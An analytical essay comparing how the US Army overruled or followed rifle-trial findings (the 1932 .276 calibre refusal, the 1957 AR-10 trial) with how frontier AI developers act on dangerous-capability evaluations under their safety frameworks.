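# Overruled Test Findings: US Army Rifle Trials, 1928–1967, and Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

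## What it means to overrule a test finding

Between 1928 and 1967 the US Army tested new infantry rifles, and more than once its leaders rejected the testers' recommendations. Companies that build advanced AI systems and some governments now test those systems for dangerous abilities, and the people who receive the results are often just as free to set them aside. Does the Army's record help predict when they will?

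The Army's most famous refusal came in 1932, when the Chief of Staff, General Douglas MacArthur, kept the standard .30-inch cartridge although a panel of officers, the Caliber Board, had recommended a smaller one. In another story, the Army turned down a rifle called the AR-10 in 1957 after a tester had praised it. Saying that the Army ignored its tests both times would group together several different failures, which need not have the same cause.

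### From test to action

Five steps lie between a test and any action based on it: measurement, interpretation, recommendation, decision and execution. A finding can be lost at any of them.

A better product can go unused even when nobody has overruled a test finding. Suppose a bus company asks its workshop to test a new make of brake pad, and the new pads are better. The workshop may miss this because it tests them only on dry roads, where every pad does well. It may notice shorter stops in the wet but attribute them to a good driver. It may believe the result but report only the stopping distances, without a recommendation, perhaps because everyone knows the budget is spent. The director may read a clear recommendation to buy the pads and refuse. Or the director may agree, but the depot keeps fitting old pads until the stock runs out. The buses run on old pads in all five cases, but the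 workshop was overruled only in the fourth, where the director refused.

Overruling a test finding here means knowingly deciding against what the testers recommended. The finding must be advisory, so that the person who decides is free to reject it. A director who never opened the report may have been negligent but did not overrule the testers.

The definition may well exclude the AR-10. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) says that the Army tested the AR-10 and found it unsatisfactory as a military weapon. If that was the official finding, the tester who admired the rifle was overruled by other testers, and the officers who refused it were following the testers' advice. The report is an internal history that the Chief of Staff ordered after a House subcommittee had investigated the M16. The panel worked from more than 3,500 documents, but the Army was examining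 itself, and Army staff agencies reviewed the text before it went out.

### How developers test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, and score the results.

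OpenAI's rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes two kinds of test. Each automated test has a preset score that serves as a warning sign. Slower "deep dives" include laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

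Developers evaluate their own models and also bring in outsiders. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would work on its premises to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Governments also test frontier models, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The developer usually reports the main results and its decision to release the model in a document called a system card.

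A test result doesn't oblige anyone to act unless a rule ties it to an action. For AI, that rule is usually in a safety framework, a developer's published account of what it will do if evaluations show a dangerous capability. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

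OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice.

The same document sets out the steps from test to action. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, weighing doubts about the tests along with the scores. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board of directors can reverse that decision. The group's recommendation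 is therefore advisory, as the Caliber Board's was in 1928. This version of the document dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising it by August 2026.

A count of overrulings at OpenAI would still miss a lot. The framework calls for the advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so the group has already made some of the tradeoffs between safety and schedule before the chief executive sees its recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. It can also decide without the group's participation, in which case there is no recommendation to overrule.

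Findings can also be lost before anyone has to overrule them, either when a model is tested or when the results are interpreted. In its log of changes to its own framework, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, admits that some evaluations in the framework's first year left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so as not to rely on that judgement alone. When a result is this open to interpretation, a developer that wants to go ahead seldom needs to overrule anybody, because a generous interpretation is enough, and the people who make it may be sincere.

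Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, draw similar lines, following international standards for managing risk. They separate the analysis of a risk from the decision whether to accept it, and both from the work of reducing it. They also keep a category for failures to carry out what everyone already agrees on. (In those standards "risk evaluation" means the judgement about acceptability, which invites confusion with the evaluation of a model.)

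Outsiders often cannot see at what stage a finding failed to affect a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's framework 75% for its rules on when to go ahead with a model. Under those rules, a leadership team asks for more tests, asks for more safeguards or approves release. The graders wanted more detail on who decides and when. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether leaders rejected a finding or made their decision before it arrived.

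### What a rifle trial compares

Calibre is the diameter of the bullet, given here in inches. The Army's standard was .30, and the smaller candidates of 1928 were .276 and .256. (The .30 calibre appears as 7.62 mm in later documents.) A more powerful cartridge shoots further and hits harder at long range, but it also produces more recoil, the backward push of the rifle against the shoulder. A heavier rifle absorbs some of the recoil but is harder to carry. Since a soldier can carry only so much weight, lighter cartridges mean more shots.

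Calibre is a rough guide to the recoil a soldier feels and the weight he carries. A semiautomatic rifle reloads itself and fires once for each pull of the trigger, while an automatic one keeps firing as long as the trigger is down. Recoil matters most in automatic fire, because each shot pushes the muzzle off target before the next. The U.S. Army panel compared the American M14, which the Army adopted in 1957, with the Soviet AK-47, which had the same nominal calibre. The Soviet cartridge was shorter, lighter and less powerful, and soldiers could fire the AK-47 automatically from the shoulder more effectively. The Army gave only designated men the lever that switches an M14 to automatic fire, along with a bipod to steady the rifle.

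No rifle is best on every measure. One that beats its rivals at 600 yards may lose to them at 100, so a trial's verdict depends partly on what the testers think soldiers do in battle. Disputes about that are disagreements over how to interpret the results, but they can be mistaken for overruling.

### Standing still and going ahead

In the best-known rifle disputes, the findings favoured adopting the rifle or cartridge tested, and when the Army rejected them it kept the one it had. Most safety findings about AI are reasons against releasing a model, or against releasing it before further work such as adding safeguards, so a developer that rejects them goes ahead with the release.

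OpenAI described a wait of this kind in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Safeguards use resources even when they cause no delay. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

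This difference can reverse a forecast. Someone who concludes from the rifle cases that large institutions are slow to adopt new things might expect AI developers to be slow to release risky models, when the worry is nearly the opposite. A more careful lesson, that organisations resist findings that upset their existing plans, could apply to both cases, since the Army planned to keep its cartridge and a developer plans to launch its model.

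Competition also has opposite effects in the two cases. A rival with a better rifle gives an army a reason to accept its testers' favourable findings, whereas a rival with a better AI model gives a developer a reason, and perhaps an excuse, to reject a finding that it should wait. The U.S. Army panel thought that the Soviet AK-47, along with experience in Korea, was perhaps why the Army began to study small, fast bullets in 1952. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe, so Anthropic will not bind itself to its full list of industry-wide safeguards alone. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the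 competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Neither policy rules out stopping. Anthropic has since made explicit that it remains free to pause, and OpenAI did pause.

Even a request for more tests has opposite effects in the two cases. When an army is deciding whether to replace a rifle, further testing keeps the old one in service, so the request can amount to a polite refusal. If a developer has a model ready for release, more testing delays it, which is usually the outcome the safety finding supports.

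A mistaken overruling is also likely to be more visible for AI than for rifles. If the Army was wrong to keep its cartridge, nobody could observe how soldiers would have fared with the other one. If a developer is wrong to release a model, the release may cause a public incident, whereas the harm from needless delay stays hidden. A list of overrulings that ended badly will therefore be longer for AI than for rifles, even if the judgement behind them was no worse.

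The contrast has exceptions. Some evaluations clear a model for release, and a cautious executive could overrule those. The Army also went through with changing the M16's gunpowder, so that episode is closer to the AI cases than the other rifle episodes are.

### What to record and what might explain it

Comparing a rifle trial with a model release takes the same facts about each:

- who ran the test
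- what they found and what they recommended
- who decided
- what reason that person gave
- what following the finding would have cost
- who could have reversed the decision
- what happened next

The reason and the cost need separate entries because officials do not always give the reason that moved them.

Popular accounts of the rifles favour tradition as the explanation. *M-16 a bureaucratic horror story* quotes Thomas McNaugher, a Rand researcher who studied the M16, on the M14's underlying premise that "the fire of the marksman" mattered most in combat. The U.S. Army panel itself lists older examples of the Army adopting new rifle designs late. In 1873 the Army chose a single-shot breechloading rifle, 32 years after Prussia first adopted a breechloader and while European armies were already moving on to repeaters. AI companies are too young to have such old habits, so if tradition is the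 main explanation for the rifle cases, we can learn little from them about AI.

The cost of change could explain much of the same evidence. A new calibre makes machine tools and ammunition stocks obsolete, so an officer who defends the old one may be attached to it or may simply have calculated the expense. For AI developers, the corresponding burdens are delay and computing power. One can test this explanation by checking whether developers act on findings that take little time or computing power to address and resist those that take a lot, regardless of how much danger the findings indicate.

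Another possible explanation is the tester's own stake in the result. The Ordnance Department designed, bought and stored the Army's weapons. Its factory in Massachusetts, Springfield Armory, designed rifles and also tested competing ones, while a separate body, the Infantry Board, tested on behalf of the men who would carry them. When the Army tried the Johnson rifle against its own Garand in 1940, it already had more than 50,000 Garands in use, and Johnson's supporters said the tests were rigged. The U.S. Army panel replied that an almost untried rifle had come second to a thoroughly tested one, which is plausible but doesn't settle whether the trial was fair. AI developers that grade their own models face the same suspicion. But a tester with a stake in the result is more likely to skew the measurement or the interpretation than to produce a finding that somebody else must overrule, so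 self-interest would lead to few overrulings and many doubtful results.

Deadlines had little to do with the 1932 refusal, which came nearly four years after the board was appointed. They could matter far more for AI. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up.

An outside authority may matter more than any of these. During the Civil War, the Union Army's ordnance officers thought repeating rifles were unreliable, and the Army tested the most famous one, the Spencer, only after President Lincoln ordered it to. AI developers now answer to outside authorities too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a second framework to show how its practices match Californian and European rules. Whether a chief executive breaks the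 law by rejecting the advisory group's recommendation may therefore depend on what the company's own framework promised.

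## The 1928 Caliber Board and the 1932 decision to keep .30 calibre

In February 1932 General Douglas MacArthur refused to adopt a smaller rifle cartridge, ending nine years of work on it. For more than three of those years, the Army had followed its testers' advice and developed its new rifle in calibre .276. Any explanation of his refusal must therefore also be consistent with the Army's earlier acceptance of that advice.

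### Pedersen's cartridge

After the First World War the Army wanted an infantry rifle that reloaded itself. *Michael Taylor on The Development of the M1 Garand and its Implications* traces the demand to new tactics at the Infantry School at Fort Benning, in which part of a unit pinned the enemy down with fire while another advanced. The standard Springfield rifle held five rounds, and the soldier had to work the bolt after every shot, which was too slow. But its long, powerful .30 cartridge suited a semiautomatic rifle poorly, because a rifle strong enough to fire it tended to be heavy and rapid fire overheated the barrel.

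In 1921 the Army was open to a calibre smaller than .30. Arms and The Man (1921), a shooting magazine, quoted a War Department circular that accepted any calibre from .25 to .30 but preferred .30. Later histories describe the 1921 requirements as demanding the .30 cartridge, but the magazine is better evidence because it printed the circular's wording at the time.

In April 1923 John Pedersen, Remington's chief designer, made the Ordnance Department an unsolicited offer of a rifle and a cartridge. He argued that a shorter, lighter cartridge would produce less heat and recoil, making a self-loading rifle much easier to design, and that the best calibre was .276. Within weeks the department hired him at $10,000 a year, gave him staff and rooms at Springfield Armory, and promised him $1.25 for each rifle the Army made under his contract. John Garand, who had designed self-loading rifles at the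 Armory since 1919, was a civil servant earning $3,500 a year with no royalties. When the department authorised an experimental rifle in a smaller calibre, it set a lower limit of 7 mm, which is almost exactly .276 of an inch.

Pedersen's cartridge fired a 125-grain bullet (about 8 grams) at roughly 2,700 feet per second. The pointed bullet that the Army had introduced for the Springfield weighed 150 grains. Ten of Pedersen's cartridges fitted into a metal clip, which the soldier pushed into the rifle whole. Pedersen's rifle began to pull out the empty case while the pressure inside was still high, so the cartridges needed a wax coating to slide free. The wax counted against his rifle, but Garand later built a rifle of the same calibre that didn't need it.

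The U.S. Army panel of 1968 confused the order of events when it wrote that Garand designed his first rifle, in 1919, for calibre .276. Pedersen's .276 cartridge did not exist until several years later. According to the National Firearms Museum, Garand first worked in .30 and adapted his design when the Army turned to .276. MacArthur's 1932 decision therefore returned him to his original calibre.

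### Pigs, goats and three sizes of bullet

The Infantry Board had tried Pedersen's rifle by the spring of 1928, and accounts of its 30 April report differ. According to the National Park Service's *Experimental rifle by John Pedersen*, the report was the first in which an Army service board recommended adopting a semiautomatic rifle. According to other histories, the board praised how quickly the rifle loaded and fired but was unwilling to give up the .30 cartridge without more tests. Both accounts could be true if the board liked the rifle but still had doubts about its calibre.

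In July the War Department appointed the Caliber Board to settle that question by recommending a calibre "for the future development of the semiautomatic shoulder rifle". That wording does not mention the Army's machine guns, which also used the .30 cartridge, or the .30 ammunition already in store.

The testers shot anaesthetised pigs with .30, .276 and .256 bullets and compared the wounds. Taylor writes that the .276 did far more damage than the .30, which dismayed traditionalists. Some objected that a fat pig was a poor substitute for a young soldier, so the Army repeated the experiment on goats, which are leaner. The .276 again did more damage than the .30, and the .256 did the most. Taylor ranks the bullets without giving measurements, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

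The result seems odd because the .30 bullet was heavier and more powerful. A rifle bullet's spin keeps it pointing forward in air. Flesh is far denser, so a bullet that enters a body tends to turn sideways, and tissue and bone knock a light bullet off its line more easily. A bullet travelling sideways tears a wider path and slows down sharply.

The energy that matters for the wound is the difference between the bullet's energy when it enters the body and its energy when it exits. If a heavy bullet enters with 2,400 foot-pounds, passes straight through and exits with 1,900, it loses 500 in the body. If a lighter bullet enters with 2,000, tumbles and exits with 800, it loses 1,200, more than twice as much, although it had less energy to begin with.

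Total energy can mislead, however, because a bullet does not slow down evenly along its path. If it turns over only after travelling some distance through flesh, it may pass through an arm or a thin body still pointing forward. Goats were a harder test for the light bullets than pigs because they are leaner and gave the bullets less flesh in which to turn, so the bullets' success on goats is better evidence.

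By the time MacArthur decided, the Army had both experiments and a calculation in favour of the smaller bullet. In 1930 Robert Kent, at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a mathematical study of how bullets move in dense materials. He showed that a smaller, faster bullet would transfer its energy to a soft target more efficiently, according to Everyday Marksman's *An Effectiveness Study of the Infantry Rifle*. Everyday Marksman's *The 1930 Report that Changed the World* lists Kent's study among the earliest significant reports behind the M16's small cartridge.

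According to the U.S. Army panel, the Caliber Board concluded that a semiautomatic rifle in .30 calibre would weigh at least as much as the Springfield, and that a lighter rifle needed a smaller, faster round. It also concluded that small, fast bullets were more lethal within a rifle's normal effective range. The board recommended .276 calibre.

The board may have had reasons not to choose .256 even if that bullet wounded best. Taylor does not date the goat tests, so they may have come too late to influence the board. The .276 also had practical advantages. Pedersen had a finished rifle and a working cartridge in that calibre, and the Ordnance Committee had asked for a .276 Garand in December 1927. The .256, at about 6.5 mm, was below the minimum calibre that the Ordnance Department had set in 1923. If practical considerations like these decided the matter, the testers had already given up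 some wounding power for a cartridge that the Army could have sooner.

The recommendation dates from 21 September 1928. It almost certainly came from the Caliber Board, since it concerned calibre and came straight after the wounding tests. Some histories credit it to the Semiautomatic Rifle Board, a separate body that compared complete rifles and met repeatedly until 1932. The two boards had different tasks and both supported .276, but their support was not fully independent, because the Caliber Board's advice determined which rifles the other board got to see.

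### Three years of following the advice

Within days, on 1 October 1928, the War Department invited inventors to submit semiautomatic rifles for a trial the following July. The rifles had to fire .276 cartridges that the Ordnance Department would supply. On 21 February 1929 the War Department ordered the Ordnance Department to stop developing Garand's .30 rifle, on the ground that the Army had approved .276.

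At the trial in July 1929, the Semiautomatic Rifle Board judged Garand's and Pedersen's rifles better than all the others. (The U.S. Army panel describes Garand's entry as a .30, but the board's own report lists it as a .276.) The board preferred Garand's, which was lighter and simpler, needed no wax and carried no royalty. It asked for up to twenty more .276 Garands. Although it favoured .276, it also asked for a .30 Garand weighing no more than 8¾ pounds, reviving work that the War Department had stopped only months earlier. MacArthur later chose the .30.

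In the spring of 1931 the Infantry and Cavalry Boards tested twenty rifles of each design (Forgotten Weapons, a firearms history website, gives the same number). The Infantry Board called the Garand the best semiautomatic rifle yet tested. Soldiers scored more hits per pound of ammunition with it. The board preferred .276 to .30 for the basic infantry weapon, and the Cavalry Board agreed in August. Only one .30 Garand existed, and some of its parts had failed in the 1931 tests. The boards therefore had good reason to prefer the .276 rifle, but they had not compared it with an equally developed .30.

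By this point, the case for the smaller round rested as much on practical advantages as on the wounds it caused. According to American Rifleman's *M1 Garand*, an early account of the rifle's adoption, the Army thought the .276 powerful enough for a shoulder weapon. It also expected the cartridge to lighten the soldier's load and make it easier to build a reliable rifle within the weight limit.

The Semiautomatic Rifle Board met again in October 1931 and finished on 4 January 1932. It recommended fixing the calibre at .276 and making 125 Garands for a year of service trials, after which it would meet again to consider final adoption. Work on a .30 rifle would continue in the meantime.

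### MacArthur's refusal

MacArthur personally disapproved the report, and on 25 February 1932 the Adjutant General, the Army's chief administrative officer, sent the board a reply. He wrote that approval would seem to "definitely commit the American Army to caliber .276", which was neither wise nor desirable, and that the Army's "war accumulations" and current business had already committed it to .30. He told the board to take on no more obligations for the .276 rifle and to work harder on the .30. The Army was to test the existing .30 prototype at once and, if it did well, build about 77 more for longer trials.

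MacArthur overruled the board outright, but only on the calibre. He accepted that the infantry should have a semiautomatic rifle and told the Army to develop Garand's. The published extracts of his letter do not dispute the wounding tests or the boards' field trials, and they do not mention range or marksmanship. His stated objection was to committing the Army to a new calibre, which the board had asked him to do at the same time as approving a relatively inexpensive trial of 125 rifles.

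Either the Secretary of War, who was MacArthur's civilian superior, or a later Chief of Staff could have reversed the decision, but neither did. Garand made small changes to the .30 prototype, it performed satisfactorily, and in March 1932 Springfield Armory received an order for eighty. After two more rounds of trials and changes, the Infantry and Cavalry Boards unanimously recommended the .30 rifle in October 1935, and the Army adopted it as the M1 in January 1936. Both boards had preferred .276 four years earlier, but their 1935 vote is not evidence that they had changed their minds about calibre, because they were by then choosing between the new rifle and the old Springfield.

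Some accounts say that MacArthur refused the .276 after checking that a .30 version would work, but the dates fit this only loosely. The letter itself ordered the test of the prototype and made the larger batch depend on the result, so the .30 version was promising but still unproven when he refused.

### Tradition or thrift

Taylor links the .30 cartridge to a strong tradition of marksmanship. In Cuba in 1898, Spanish troops with Mauser rifles outranged the Americans, who advanced under fire they could not return before charging San Juan Hill. The Army responded with the Springfield and a cartridge that could reach targets more than a kilometre away. Officers also grew up on stories of frontier sharpshooters, and the M1 still had sights that adjusted out to 1,200 yards.

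Tradition does not easily explain the 1932 decision, though, because the Infantry and Cavalry Boards both asked for the smaller round, and officers devoted to long-range shooting should have been common there. Taylor concludes that MacArthur's own reasons were mainly administrative and logistical. Kern, an Army major, goes further in the thesis *The Influence of Organizational Culture on the Acquisition of the M16 Rifle* (2006), arguing that marksmanship was the one part of the Army's culture that the .276 proposal did not challenge.

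Kern blames a "culture of thrift". Ordnance officers were used to working with small budgets and rarely asked for more money, and senior officers saw themselves as stewards of the taxpayer's funds. In Kern's account, MacArthur refused .276 because the Army held large stocks of .30 ammunition and would have had to supply separate cartridges for rifles and machine guns. Thrift also helped the defenders of marksmanship, because changing slowly to save money kept the marksman's rifle in service.

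*Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Raber, Malone and colleagues, 1989), a history of Springfield Armory, supports the idea of such a habit of thrift. Before the First World War, most of the Army's work on semiautomatic rifles went into attempts to convert the Springfield rifle, which would have avoided expensive retooling. At least six of the two dozen rifles the Army tested were conversions, and none succeeded. But the book also describes fifteen years of extremely limited military spending after the war, first because Congress was isolationist and then because of the Depression. With so little money available, even an officer with no habit of thrift would have had to consider the cost of a new cartridge in 1932.

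MacArthur's approval of a new rifle is better evidence of his reasoning than the general state of the budget. The rifle was itself a large expense, and the Armory needed more than two years to make the tools, fixtures and gauges for producing the M1 in quantity. A general who refused expense by reflex would have kept the Springfield. MacArthur rejected only the additional burden of changing the ammunition, which looks more like a judgement about costs than a habit. However, the published extracts of the letter contain no calculations, and it is unclear whether anyone had made them.

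The U.S. Army panel attributes the objections to the Ordnance Department, which it says did not want a new cartridge and cited supply problems, higher costs and the waste of existing .30 weapons and machine tools. MacArthur, in the panel's words, "sided with the Ordnance Department position". The panel took its account of these objections from a 1947 book by Phillip Sharpe, so it does not date from the time of the decision, but it agrees well with the Adjutant General's letter.

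Ordnance had earlier supported Pedersen's work. It had hired him and made his ammunition, and in December 1925 the office of the Chief of Ordnance wrote that it was "very pleased" with a demonstration of his rifle. In the same letter, the office asked for drawings of the rifle in .30. In July 1926 the Ordnance Committee called for tests to settle the calibre and wanted a .30 Garand built as well. The department seems to have been willing to pay for experiments with .276 while keeping .30 as an option. That would explain why it supported the research for years but objected when the Army was about to switch.

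Its objections also worked partly against each other. If the Army had changed its machine guns to .276 along with its rifles, the stored ammunition and much of the machinery would have lost their use. If the machine guns had stayed with .30, they could have used up the old stocks, but every infantry company would have needed two kinds of cartridge. The Army could not have suffered both problems in full. It could not have escaped both either, and for a poor army each was a serious nuisance. (The Army raised similar arguments about supply against the AR-15 in 1959.)

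Avoiding royalties is a less convincing motive for keeping .30. The 1929 board had counted freedom from royalties among the Garand's advantages, and Pedersen held a patent on the .276 cartridge. But his contract capped his royalties at $400,000, and going back to .30 did not end his claims. He said the M1's clip copied his own, and in January 1940 he billed the government $1.25 for each of the first 13,024 rifles, which the Comptroller General refused to pay.

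The most likely explanation is that the testers and MacArthur were answering different questions. The War Department had asked the Caliber Board which calibre was best for a semiautomatic rifle, and the evidence supported .276 well. MacArthur had to supply a whole army with very little money. Its machine guns and automatic rifles used .30, and it already had a large stock of .30 ammunition. He could accept all the testers' results and still reject their recommendation, because nobody had asked them to study its biggest drawbacks.

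### Whether the refusal was a mistake

The U.S. Army panel called the M1 the best general service rifle of the Second World War, and Taylor notes that no other army issued a semiautomatic as its standard infantry rifle. The M1's official rate was 24 aimed shots a minute, while British soldiers, with one of the fastest bolt-action rifles ever made, trained to fire 15. But these comparisons are all with bolt-action rifles. The .276 Garand was also semiautomatic, so the M1's record shows that MacArthur's choice was good enough, but not whether the .276 would have been better.

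Taylor thinks it might have been, and calls the refusal a "modest mistake". Most infantry firefights in the war took place well within 300 metres, where the .30's long range was of little use. The bigger cartridge reduced the M1's clip from ten rounds to eight. Rifle squads went from carrying one Browning Automatic Rifle, a light machine gun that also fired .30, to carrying two, and Taylor takes this as a sign that M1s alone could not produce enough fire. But two more rounds in each clip would hardly have replaced an automatic weapon. The heavy cartridge also had the advantage of energy to spare for working the mechanism when sand or mud got in.

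The National Park Service's *Post WWII Rifle Development* reports that wartime experience with the M1 showed the need for a lighter rifle with a larger magazine. This gives some support to the Caliber Board, which had warned in 1928 that a .30 semiautomatic would be no lighter than the Springfield. The smaller cartridge would have helped with both needs.

The supply argument looks weaker in hindsight than it did in 1932. American factories later made billions of cartridges, and Taylor judges that the wartime Army could easily have distributed two kinds. It did issue support troops a second type of rifle, the M1 carbine, which fired a less powerful cartridge. But MacArthur could not have counted on wartime budgets in the middle of the Depression, and it is not obvious that he could have afforded to convert the machine guns to .276 as well. When the Army returned to a bore of about .276 in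 2022, it planned to use the new 6.8 mm round in a machine gun as well as a rifle.

MacArthur's decision to stop the trial is harder to defend. The board had proposed a year of service with 125 rifles while work on the .30 continued, and he could have allowed that without committing to a calibre. For the price of a small batch of rifles and their ammunition, the Army would have learned how troops managed with two cartridges and what the change would cost. His objection to the board's report suggests he may have feared that a trial would itself create a commitment. Because he ended work on the .276, the Army could not compare it in service with the finished .30 rifle.

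## The AR-10 at Springfield Armory, 1956–57

Springfield Armory's report on the AR-10 was unfavourable, so the Army did not overrule the test findings when it rejected the rifle in 1957, as MacArthur had when he refused a board's recommendation in 1932. Popular accounts say that the Armory called the AR-10 the best lightweight automatic rifle it had ever tested and that the Army ignored this praise, but the praise comes from a story told by one of the rifle's makers.

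### Where the praise comes from

ArmaLite, a small Californian company owned by the aircraft manufacturer Fairchild, developed the AR-10. Charles Dorchester, an engineer from the aircraft industry, had started the business in 1952 with George Sullivan, a patent attorney. In an account quoted by the firearms magazine Small Arms Defense Journal, Dorchester said he looked over the shoulder of an Armory tester who had just fired the rifle and saw him write that it was "the best lightweight automatic rifle ever tested at Springfield Arsenal". A few minutes later, Dorchester said, the tester's supervisor read the remark and erased it.

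Dorchester said he saw this himself, so his story is better than hearsay. But in the quoted passage he does not name the tester or the supervisor, or give a date. He also had a lasting interest in the company's reputation, since he bought out its main backer in 1971 and became chairman. Historians cannot check an erased note, so the story depends on his word.

Even if he remembered the note accurately, it was one man's opinion after firing the rifle. The tester may have written it before the worst failures, and a rifle that is pleasant to shoot can still be unsafe. The standard for "best lightweight automatic rifle" may also have been low. The U.S. Army panel of 1968 thought that even the M14, which the Army chose instead, was not really acceptable for automatic fire from the shoulder. The supervisor's motive is also uncertain. He may have wanted to protect the Armory's own rifle, or he may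 have thought that a test record should list stoppages and breakages without superlatives.

The story also contradicts the popular claim based on it, that the officers who chose the Army's rifle ignored the remark. If the supervisor erased the remark within minutes, those officers never read it.

### The aluminium barrel

The AR-10's main attraction was its low weight. Time reported it in about December 1956 as 6.8 pounds, against 9½ for the M1 Garand and about 8½ for the T44, the Armory's own design for a new rifle. Eugene Stoner, ArmaLite's chief designer, had made the receiver, which houses the moving parts, from aluminium and the stock from plastic. Gas from the fired cartridge ran through a tube straight into the bolt mechanism, so the rifle didn't need the heavy rod that worked the action in a Garand. The barrel and stock were in one line, so the recoil pushed straight back into the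 shoulder and lifted the muzzle less.

Sullivan wanted a light barrel too. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, ArmaLite made the barrels by pressing aluminium around a rifled stainless steel liner, although Stoner had fought for ordinary military steel. American Rifleman's *The AR-10 Story* (2018) reports that he feared the two metals would separate and the barrel might burst under rapid fire. Aluminium loses strength when it heats up, and it expands about twice as much as steel. After a long burst, the aluminium sleeve supports the liner less, and the liner has to contain more of the pressure. That pressure averaged 45,500 pounds per square inch in a batch of the same type of cartridge that the Army used in a later test.

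Sullivan overruled Stoner, presumably to save weight. Stoner had given him an engineer's warning, not a test finding, so the decision falls outside this report's strict definition of overruling. It still resembles an overruled safety finding more closely than anything the Army did to the AR-10, because Sullivan's own expert told him the rifle might fail dangerously and he went ahead anyway.

### Two rifles on trial

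The Armory tested two rifles, numbers 1002 and 1004, and they began to fail almost immediately. Small Arms Defense Journal lists broken extractors (the claws that pull out the empty case), cartridges that failed to feed, pierced primers and bent gas tubes. The compensator, a muzzle device that reduces recoil, also failed. The Armory sent the rifles back to ArmaLite, which fixed what it could in the time available and made a new titanium compensator.

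The worst failure came on the 5,564th round from rifle number 1002, which the testers were firing on automatic. An eight-inch split opened along the left side of the barrel and handguard, just missing the shooter's hand, and the bullet came out through it. Metallurgists found that stress cracks covered the surface and that the liner was too weak. Stoner worked all weekend to make ordinary steel barrels, and the trial resumed about a week after the accident.

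The new barrels did not change the Armory's verdict. In its final report, which ArmaLite disputed, the Armory called the AR-10 "not satisfactory as a military rifle", according to American Rifleman, and judged it unsafe, among other faults. The Armory also estimated that proper development would take at least five more years, according to Small Arms Defense Journal.

The 1968 panel confirms the verdict in one line. Its footnote cites a letter of 11 March 1957 from Jacob Devers of Fairchild to General Willard Wyman, the head of Continental Army Command, rather than the Armory's report. The panel therefore seems to have taken the result from the losing side's own correspondence, written within weeks of the trial, so it is unlikely that the Army invented the unfavourable verdict afterwards to justify itself.

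The sources disagree about dates. Small Arms Defense Journal says the rifles arrived early in 1956 and returned in 1957 after repairs. American Rifleman says the tests began in late 1956, and dates both the burst barrel and the final report to February 1957. The National Park Service, which runs a museum at the Armory, says the AR-10 left the trials in 1956 after the barrel blew up. American Rifleman's dates fit the other evidence best, because Time reported around December 1956 that the Army had begun testing the rifle, and Devers wrote his letter in March. If those dates are right, the Armory finished its report less than four weeks after the accident.

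### The Army's decision

When the AR-10's trial began, the Army was close to choosing the T44. Its research and development staff had recommended producing the T44 at $95 a rifle, and Time estimated that the Army had already spent $12 million testing and developing the T44 and its Belgian rival. Even so, General Maxwell Taylor, the Chief of Staff, said he would delay his decision while he watched the AR-10's tests. The report on the AR-10 was unfavourable, and on 1 May 1957 the Secretary of the Army announced that the T44 would become the Army's new rifle, the M14.

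The Army's leaders therefore waited for the testers' finding on the AR-10 and then acted in line with it, rather than overruling a favourable one.

The Army followed this finding, but that is not strong evidence that it respected its testers, because the finding let it keep the rifle it already preferred. Choosing the AR-10 would have meant relying on a rifle that had just burst or waiting perhaps five years for a better one. The Secretary of Defense could have reopened the choice, but the M14 went into production in 1959.

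### A rival to the Armory's own rifle

Dorchester's story deserves more attention than one person's account usually would, because the Armory was judging a competitor to its own T44. The T44 had recently come close to losing to another competitor, the FAL, made by the Belgian company Fabrique Nationale. Small Arms Review, another firearms magazine, reports that the T44 did badly against the FAL at Fort Benning in the summer of 1953. The T44 jammed, and blocks that the Armory had fitted inside to adapt an older design kept coming loose. The National Park Service records a recommendation that August to drop the T44. Army headquarters at Fort Monroe privately picked the FAL and let the T44 continue to winter trials in Alaska only for comparison.

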